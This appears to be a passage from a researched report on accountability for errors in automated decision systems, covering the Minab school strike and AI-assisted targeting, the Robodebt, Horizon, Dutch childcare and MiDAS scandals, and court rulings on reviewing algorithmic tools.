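An Associated Press investigation, described in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, found that at least one American missile struck the Minab school. There is no final count of the dead. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the school stood on land that had once belonged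 to a military compound, but that satellite images taken years before the strike showed walls, separate entrances and a playground.

The American military was also using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to do so. This does not establish that Maven selected the school.

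In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile meant for the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Even if the mission is right about the point of impact, the strike could have been a mistake, because a target list could have wrongly described the school as military.

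Most of what we know about the causes of the strike comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. In March, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error. By September, press reports listed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, hurried targeting and over-reliance on AI. Anonymous officials may have their own reasons for preferring one explanation to another.

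Outdated intelligence is the best supported of these causes, because commercial satellite images independently show that the site had changed. The warning was apparently a note by an American analyst. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, describes how the analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a similar account. If these accounts are accurate, "ignored" is probably the wrong word, because the people who approved the target may never have seen the note.

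The claim of over-reliance on AI is vaguer. Its most specific version is that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. If so, they relied on a check that the software may never have been designed to make, which would be automation bias.

Other reports put less weight on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error. Militaries made similar mistakes before AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner,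 killing 290 people. A tool that connected the analyst's note to the target list might even have prevented the school strike.

Reports also conflict about the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that ran inside Maven. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role it had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026). He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use of Claude did not violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

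Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the investigators counted reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the contributing causes. Without the inquiry's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the software was at fault or only the way people used it.

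The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By comparison, after an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the military published a redacted report within seven months.

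### What each party could answer for

Thompson's questions about contribution, knowledge and freedom apply to each of the people and companies involved in Minab. The analyst who wrote the note seems to have noticed the right thing. Whoever ran the main database could explain why the correction had not reached it almost seven years later.

The staff who approved the target could answer for whether they looked at recent images, which were commercially available. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military. But these staff are also the most likely moral crumple zone, because they may have had very little time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many people worked at once and may have prepared targets in advance. Their commanders chose that pace and could answer for how much checking it allowed. Pete Hegseth, the defence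 secretary, had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January and could answer for its safeguards and for the delay in publishing the findings.

Palantir could be held responsible for what it told the military about Maven's limits. It may be reasonable for a vendor to leave the accuracy of the data to its customer, but only if the customer's staff know they are responsible for it, and some apparently did not. The customer shares the responsibility. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

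Anthropic could answer for the terms on which it supplied Claude and for whether it can find out how customers use it. Amodei's statement that a human made the decision may well be true, but it leaves out what that person saw and how long they had to consider it. Without that information, a company cannot tell whether its condition of human control means much in practice.

Few forums could force answers to these questions. American law bars most lawsuits against the government over wartime combat and harm abroad, and courts have extended some of this protection to military contractors. In 1996, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of those killed by the *Vincennes*, without admitting legal liability. The UN mission can publish conclusions but cannot compel the Pentagon to produce its records.

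Congress has more power because it controls the military's budget. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation. In this case, secrecy is a greater obstacle to accountability than being unable to predict what a learning machine will do. Several identifiable people had enough knowledge or control to be responsible, and the Pentagon's unpublished investigation may already show who they were.

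## Why do errors go uncorrected after people complain?

Courts, auditors and public inquiries have examined four older failures far more openly than the Minab strike. Public bodies in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and Michigan used software to help decide who owed them money or had committed fraud, and falsely accused thousands of people. In each case people complained and officials received warnings, yet the accusations went on for between two and sixteen years. These cases are famous because they ended so badly, so they can show how complaints fail but not how often. An agency that fixes its errors promptly rarely faces an inquiry.

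### Robodebt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight. Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services took a person's annual pay from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the department compared this average with the income people had reported while on benefits and based a debt on the difference.

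Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. To simplify the rules, let the full benefit be $550 a fortnight, falling by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Someone who earns *y* dollars, where *y* is between 100 and 1,200, should then receive

B(*y*) = 550 − 0.5 × (*y* − 100)

The worker earned $26,000 over 26 fortnights, which averages $1,000.

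| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | none claimed | $550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $100 |

The worker correctly received $7,150 over 13 fortnights. Averaging made the correct amount appear to be $1,300, so the department would demand $5,850 from someone who had reported every dollar and owed nothing. A 10 percent penalty would bring the bill to $6,435. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Social policy researcher Peter Whiteford pointed out on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits do not work regular full-time hours.

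Before Robodebt, the department had seldom used averaging, and usually when the recipient agreed and other evidence suggested a regular income, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, and if they did not, the department used the averaged figure. From July 2016 an online system did most of this without an official looking at the case. In a pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 percent never responded, far more than the department had assumed. Some people could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Staff drafted a brief about the pilot for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but a manager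 stopped it.

The first warnings came before the scheme began. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. The same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed. Some differences may have been small, but a method that rarely matches manual calculation needs other evidence to support it.

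Officials responded to the legal objection by removing the mention of averaging from the proposal. The version ministers considered in March 2015 stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The royal commission that later investigated Robodebt concluded that one senior official had set out to mislead the Cabinet. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry. Morrison rejected the finding.

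Once the scheme was running, warnings came from many sources. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to the secretary in January 2017. That month an acting secretary asked for legal advice on averaging, and the commission found that the secretary had that work stopped. The secretary later decided that the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers should not deliver their nearly finished report, because the report was damaging.

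The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, also opened an investigation in early 2017. The Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then sent it but falsely said the scheme had changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's report relied heavily on the department's assurance that Robodebt was lawful. Both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme, which made the scheme harder to challenge.

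People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often did better. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal ruled that income averaging was unlawful and did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's incomes. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that not appealing also kept the tribunal's reasoning from the public, because its first-level rulings were unpublished and an appeal would have made them public.

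The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read the robodebt ruling, and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). But the number of decisions does not explain why the error went uncorrected, because by May 2017 the department's chief lawyer had a list of cases that included this one, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal.

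In August 2018, an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. Lawsuits in the Federal Court led to the correction. When a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, sued in 2019, the department cut her debt to zero, so the court never ruled on averaging in her case. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts solely from averages. By then it had claimed A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, and The New Daily reports that it had collected more than A$750 million of that.

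### Horizon

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices as small businesses. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu, and software faults sometimes made money appear to be missing. The Post Office told sub-postmasters to make up the shortfall themselves. It also prosecuted many of them for theft and false accounting, which it could do without the police or the public prosecutor. Courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

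Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times in 2004 about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in *Post Office v Castleton* (2007) the High Court held that he had to prove the accounts he had signed were wrong. The data that might have helped him belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in legal costs.

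Sub-postmasters who called the helpline had no way to find out about each other, and many recall being told that nobody else had such problems, but Fujitsu's engineers kept logs of known errors. The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and in 2012 the Post Office hired forensic accountants, Second Sight, to investigate. In July 2013, Second Sight reported on two faults that had affected dozens of branches. The same month, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of, which made past convictions unsafe.

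The Post Office did not pass this advice on to the people it had convicted. It ended Second Sight's work in 2015 and kept insisting that Horizon was robust. Admitting the faults would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions it had obtained itself.

The correction came after 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued together. As a group they could compare hundreds of unexplained shortfalls, where a single defendant could show only one, and could pay experts to examine Fujitsu's records. In December 2019, fifteen years after Castleton's calls, the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that the early version was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024, but only after a television drama had made the case famous.

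### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays working parents an allowance towards childcare. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over very small mistakes (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a parent had received €10,000 but could not document €200 of their own contribution, the tax office could demand the whole €10,000 back.

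DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one family from whom the tax office demanded €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. With penalties, the debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took the couple's two daughters into care.

From 2013, a risk model scored applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the model counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor and did not show staff why a score was high. According to NL Times (2020), officials also treated dual nationality as suspicious, and parents lost the allowance without being told why. Without knowing the reasons, parents would have found it hard to answer the accusations against them.

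In March 2017 a lawyer inside the tax office advised that it had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal in 2020 did not receive her memo until that autumn. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman also called for compensation for 232 families whose payments the office had stopped because it suspected their childcare agency.

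The courts helped these parents less than the tribunal had helped Australians. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the rule of full repayment for years, until it reversed its position in October 2019. Before then, a parent who appealed would probably lose, and the tax office could take each ruling as confirmation that it was right. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two persistent members of parliament did more than the courts to expose the pattern.

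The 2020 parliamentary inquiry found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges all had a part in the affair, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The cabinet resigned in January 2021. A second inquiry reached a similar conclusion about Dutch fraud policy as a whole, finding that the cabinet and parliament had failed the public, agencies had acted unlawfully and the judiciary had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

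### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Australia's system, it spread wages evenly over a period, in this case a quarter, so it could show income in weeks when a person had not worked. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. The agency could find a person who did not answer within ten days guilty of fraud, and that person would have to repay the benefit plus a fine of up to four times that amount. Someone with $1,000 in disputed benefits could therefore owe $5,000 before interest.

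MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a later state review of some of these cases found that 93 percent of the fraud determinations were wrong. The problem was partly technical. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records of a major fault in importing data, which meant the system often flagged people for fraud without all the information it needed.

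Many people accused of fraud by Michigan's automated unemployment system learned of the accusation too late to appeal. The state's auditor found in 2016 that the unemployment agency had not given people proper notice, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Of the fraud findings that people did appeal, only 8 percent were upheld. Losing 92 percent of appeals gave the agency strong evidence of a fault in the system, although people who appeal are likely to have better cases than average.

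The appeals system was also overloaded. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of all unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. An advocate told the broadcaster about claimants who took time off work and gathered documents for a fraud hearing, only to have the case dismissed when they arrived. When a case is dismissed this way, the claimant is spared but no judge examines how the accusation arose.

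Michigan took about two years to stop the automatic findings made by its MiDAS system, much less time than the other three governments. The state had an independent auditor who could examine the system as a whole, and MiDAS was wrong so often that lawyers soon saw the same error in one client's case after another. The agency said it would have employees check the findings from the autumn of 2015, shortly before the auditor published. In January 2017, the state settled a federal lawsuit brought with the help of a car workers' union and committed to reviewing past cases.

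### Where the complaints went

In all four cases, people had to disprove a claim when someone else held most of the evidence. Sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's data. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients might therefore need payslips that were more than five years old, from employers that no longer existed. An official with legal power to demand records could have obtained them more easily. Making recipients collect the records saved the agency money, but it also meant that the agency no longer saw the evidence that would have exposed its mistakes.

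The agencies also learned nothing from people who stayed silent. The Australian department reported that about 80 percent of its letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent its error rate. The true rate was probably much higher. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people did not reply, as in the pilot, and the department gave all of them a debt. Only 200 of the 800 debts would then have come from the 400 people who replied, so half of those who replied would have owed nothing. The department never re-examined most of the silent cases, so it had no record of how many were wrong.

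Because few people appeal, the error rate looks lower than it is. An agency might issue 10,000 debts, of which 4,000 are wrong. If 5 percent of the people wrongly charged appeal and win, the agency reverses 200 debts. A manager who counts only reversals will then put the error rate at 2 percent, when it is actually 40 percent.

Language models could change this by making appeals easier to write. Janina Boughey, a scholar of public law, reports in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these models have drastically increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies. More complaints would reveal more errors if someone looked for patterns in them, but otherwise they might only lengthen the queue, as in Michigan.

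The Australian departments learned little even from successful appeals, because they treated each one as an isolated case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports the royal commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions. A Federal Court judge held that much of the hardship could have been avoided if the government had heeded those decisions or appealed them. The problem has continued since Robodebt. The Ombudsman investigated how four Australian agencies learned from tribunal cases and found that they made too little use of the results, particularly when a case settled before a ruling.

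In October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would recalculate another group of debts using its own reading of the law, although a recent tribunal ruling had cast doubt on its method. The department may be entitled to do this because a tribunal decides only the case in front of it, but it is again declining to apply an unfavourable ruling to everyone else.

Competent administration may make errors harder for outsiders to see. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that these governments resolve errors internally before they become a political issue. Such governments may also make fewer errors, and a count of public incidents cannot distinguish the two explanations.

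Some failures to respond had little to do with missing information. Robodebt's savings were part of the government's plan for a balanced budget, and the commission described officials who were afraid to deliver bad news. According to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database, a Michigan fund made up mostly of fines from fraud cases grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state's budget. Each false accusation could improve the state's accounts, so anyone who watched only those accounts would not have noticed a problem. This does not prove that anyone kept MiDAS running for the money.

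A better complaints system would have helped where officials did not know about a pattern, as seems to have been true of many helpline staff and junior caseworkers. It would have had less effect on the senior officials in Australia and at the Post Office who already had legal advice. They changed course when someone outside the organisation could force them to disclose documents or defend the practice in open court.

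### How far was the software to blame?

Reporters often describe these cases as failures of algorithms. One way to test this is to ask what would have happened if the same people had pursued the same policies with paper files.

In the Netherlands, most of the harm would probably have occurred without the risk model. Having to repay everything over a small mistake ruined families however the tax office had selected them, and the office stopped payments to the 232 families because of the childcare agency they used, not their risk scores. Politicians from nearly every party had demanded a hard line on fraud. Reinier van Zutphen, the National Ombudsman, told parliament that the government used the word "fraud" for anyone who made a misstep (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). The model mainly affected who was harmed, because it directed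 the office's attention to people without Dutch nationality.

Robodebt's averaging was unlawful whether a computer or a clerk did it. In the scheme's first year, before the online system existed, staff processed cases by hand and already used averaging far more than before. In early 2017 the minister reinstated a manual step before any averaged debt could be raised, but the unlawful debts continued for almost three more years. The scheme lasted because officials concealed the legal problem, while the software increased its scale. If staff had needed to collect payslips for every case, as a lawful process required, the department could not have afforded to pursue hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom owed too little to justify the work.

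Horizon is different because the false shortfalls came from the software. Clerks make arithmetical errors on paper too, but a sub-postmaster could have found those by checking the books. Faults are normal in a large computer system, though, and an organisation that took its callers seriously might have found these within a year or two. They led to criminal convictions because the Post Office withheld what it knew. Its chair, Nigel Railton, acknowledged in a Post Office statement (2025) that many people had made harmful choices over two decades and that the organisation had not listened.

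The evidence against automation itself is strongest in Michigan. The cases with a 93 percent error rate were those that MiDAS had decided without any human involvement, while staff had taken some part in most of the rest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had reversed about 47.5 percent of the findings it had reviewed that year, from a group of about 28,000. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped, but it is large enough to suggest that they prevented many errors. Even so, the state was wrong nearly half the time when people were involved, which suggests that its rules and data caused errors as well as the lack of reviewers.

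These failures did not depend on machine learning. Robodebt, Horizon and MiDAS ran on fixed rules and arithmetic. The Dutch risk model did learn from past cases, but the repayment rule would have been as harsh without it. The royal commission described Robodebt's automation as a set of business rules that could take only defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Anybody who understood averaging could have found the flaw by hand. A more readable tool would have made little difference in Australia, because the officials who mattered already understood how the existing one worked.

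Feedback can fail even when errors are common. MiDAS and Robodebt were wrong so often that anyone who checked a small sample would have noticed, so they don't fit the claim that officials may relax because a tool is usually right. Horizon comes closer, since most branches balanced on most days, and the Post Office cited this general record against each sub-postmaster who complained. If complaints about a very poor tool can go unheeded for years, the rarer complaints about a good one are probably even easier to dismiss.

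### Compensation and prosecutions by 2026

People falsely accused by Michigan's unemployment agency had to win the right to sue it for damages under the state constitution, which the state's supreme court granted in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The state agreed to pay $20 million later that year. A union newspaper, Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020), put the number of people falsely accused at up to 40,000, so the settlement could average as little as $500 per person. In December 2023 the agency was still planning to replace the old system, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

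The Dutch state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, but much of the damage cannot be repaired with money. By one official count, the courts had removed 3,104 children from affected families, though another report puts the number at just over 1,600. It is not clear how many of these removals the debts caused. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help with a removal. Thirty had received extended visiting rights, and in 23 cases the children were home again. Prosecutors decided in 2021 not to open a criminal case against the tax office, which as part of the state is largely immune from prosecution.

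In Australia, the government had cancelled all debts based on averaging by 2020 and settled a first class action for A$112 million. The royal commission's findings led to a second settlement, which a judge approved in June 2026. The scheme was meant to save money but has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million from the second settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), or A$3,800 each on average. The payments are due before the end of 2026 and will be tax-free, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports.

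Individual officials have faced milder consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve officials, including two former secretaries, had breached the public service's code of conduct. The royal commission had also referred several people for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter, which became public only in 2026. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet that expects none of the ministers to be held to account, reports that the chapter named five officials and Scott Morrison. A referral is a request to investigate and does not establish wrongdoing.

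British payments per person have been much larger. More than £1.2 billion had gone to 9,100 people, an average of about £130,000, by the time Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*. The scheme for people who had covered shortfalls closed to new claims in January 2026. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that in June a parliamentary committee called on ministers to clear the remaining claims by the end of the year and on Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately. The benefits department, which had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters itself, had still not finished reviewing those cases in July, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

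The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, dealt with compensation and the human cost. It found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) also lists what senior people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, and when, as an issue, but the inquiry left it for the final report. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, that report will appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and even this is unlikely. The police are waiting for it before they recommend any charges, and some victims are likely to die before then.

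## Can courts, parliaments and auditors review a decision made with a tool?

Lawsuits forced the corrections in the Robodebt and Horizon cases. Court review is harder when a company owns the model, when a rule of evidence presumes the computer was working correctly, or when an agency refuses to release its code or reasons. Courts have accepted each of these obstacles in some cases and overcome it in others.

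### Secret scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, partly because the risk-assessment tool COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk, and imposed six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score because its vendor, Northpointe, treated the calculation as a trade secret.

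In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's challenge to the use of a COMPAS score in his sentencing. The court reasoned that he could see the score, check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with it, and argue that other facts showed it was wrong. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the score must warn, among other things, that the weighting is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.

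A judge can easily satisfy these conditions formally, since the crime and the defendant's record almost always provide other reasons for the sentence. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody can test that. The warnings may not help much, given the earlier finding that instructions did not prevent automation bias.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS" was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. But the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

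A federal court in Texas was less willing to accept a secret score. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS that compared their students' progress on standardised tests with the state average. The software divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of how far the result might vary by chance. A resulting score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five groups, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

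SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with much more access than a teacher would have. If a teacher did find a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because the district would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over urine tests. An appeals court had overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed and so could not be retested. The judge agreed that teachers also needed a way to test their scores. SAS, which produced the scores, could keep its method secret, but if it did, the district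 could not dismiss teachers based on scores they had no way to check.

This ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the district settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The teachers had already lost their argument that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions. American courts apply a lenient test to such policies, which allows a government to use an imprecise tool. The ruling therefore protected a teacher's chance to find a miscalculation, but it didn't help a teacher whose score was misleading despite being calculated correctly.

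In Idaho, lawyers managed to examine how the state had built its tool. The health department used a program to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. For one woman, the program started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then made further adjustments. Some recipients sued after the department cut their budgets in 2011.

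*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, recounts the sworn testimony of the department's research analyst. The department started with 3,512 records, but so many were wrong or incomplete that it built the tool from only 733. It estimated that up to 15 percent of people would get too small a budget, but never checked how many did. Staff had previously reviewed budgets by hand and raised 62 percent of those they reviewed, but the department had abolished this step.

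The judge held that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represented the participants. Idaho later considered a replacement tool whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from reading the manual, and another judge ruled that this secrecy was also unconstitutional.

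Access to the tool did not quickly produce fair budgets. By the 2016 ruling, the participants' lawyers had earned more than $400,000 in fees over four years. The state agreed that year to develop a new system, but in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

These cases differ largely because the tools played different roles. Idaho's program set the budget, and a low score in Houston was itself a ground for dismissal, so a fair hearing required examining the calculation. COMPAS was formally one factor among several. But Kentucky judges changed their decisions in response to recommendations they were free to ignore, so the fact that a score is advisory is a weak reason to leave it unexamined.

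### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, argued that it was burdensome and that most computer errors are either obvious or come from wrong data.

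The presumption saves time when a device is simple and widely tested. It is much less reasonable for a large accounting system, which can work in thousands of branches and fail in one. The person challenging such a system may also need evidence that only its owner has, as sub-postmasters did with Horizon.

Defendants can sometimes overcome the presumption if experts get access to the system. In 2014, prosecutors in Wales accused two nurses of inventing patients' blood-sugar readings, because the hospital's computer had no matching records. An engineer from the manufacturer turned out to have deleted data. The judge excluded the computer evidence and the prosecution collapsed.

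In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly in criminal cases. It proposed to exclude routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings from any change, because having to prove that every device works would slow down ordinary trials. The call closed that April and did not itself change the law. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had earlier proposed that anyone relying on a computer system should first disclose its known faults and error logs. This would take much less work than proving that the system works, and it would give a defendant a starting point for challenging the evidence.

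### Access to reasons and code

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the check had worked, and Dun & Bradstreet claimed this was a trade secret. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to know which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how.

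The court said that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The right to an explanation covers automated decisions, and the same court had held in its SCHUFA ruling that these can include a credit score that a lender relies on heavily.

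An explanation of one decision may not reveal an error that affects everyone. A woman could learn that her income counted against her without discovering that the program miscalculated everyone's income. To find such an error, someone has to compare many cases or read the code.

Civio, a Spanish transparency group, tried to review BOSCO, a government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio found that BOSCO was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts accepted its arguments. In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access, ruling that the public's right to information covered the code.

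The ruling is most useful for programs like BOSCO, because a programmer can compare their fixed rules with the law. Reviewers of a machine learning tool would need the trained model as well as the code.

### Rulings on a whole scheme

A court can also rule on whether an agency may use a tool at all, without deciding whether a particular output was right. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked. The judges could rule without knowing whether SyRI was accurate. The government did not appeal.

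South Africa's High Court also ruled on a whole scheme, the Social Relief of Distress grant of 370 rand (about $23) a month. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and software searched bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. Commercial banks do some of these checks under contract, according to May (2026) in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*.

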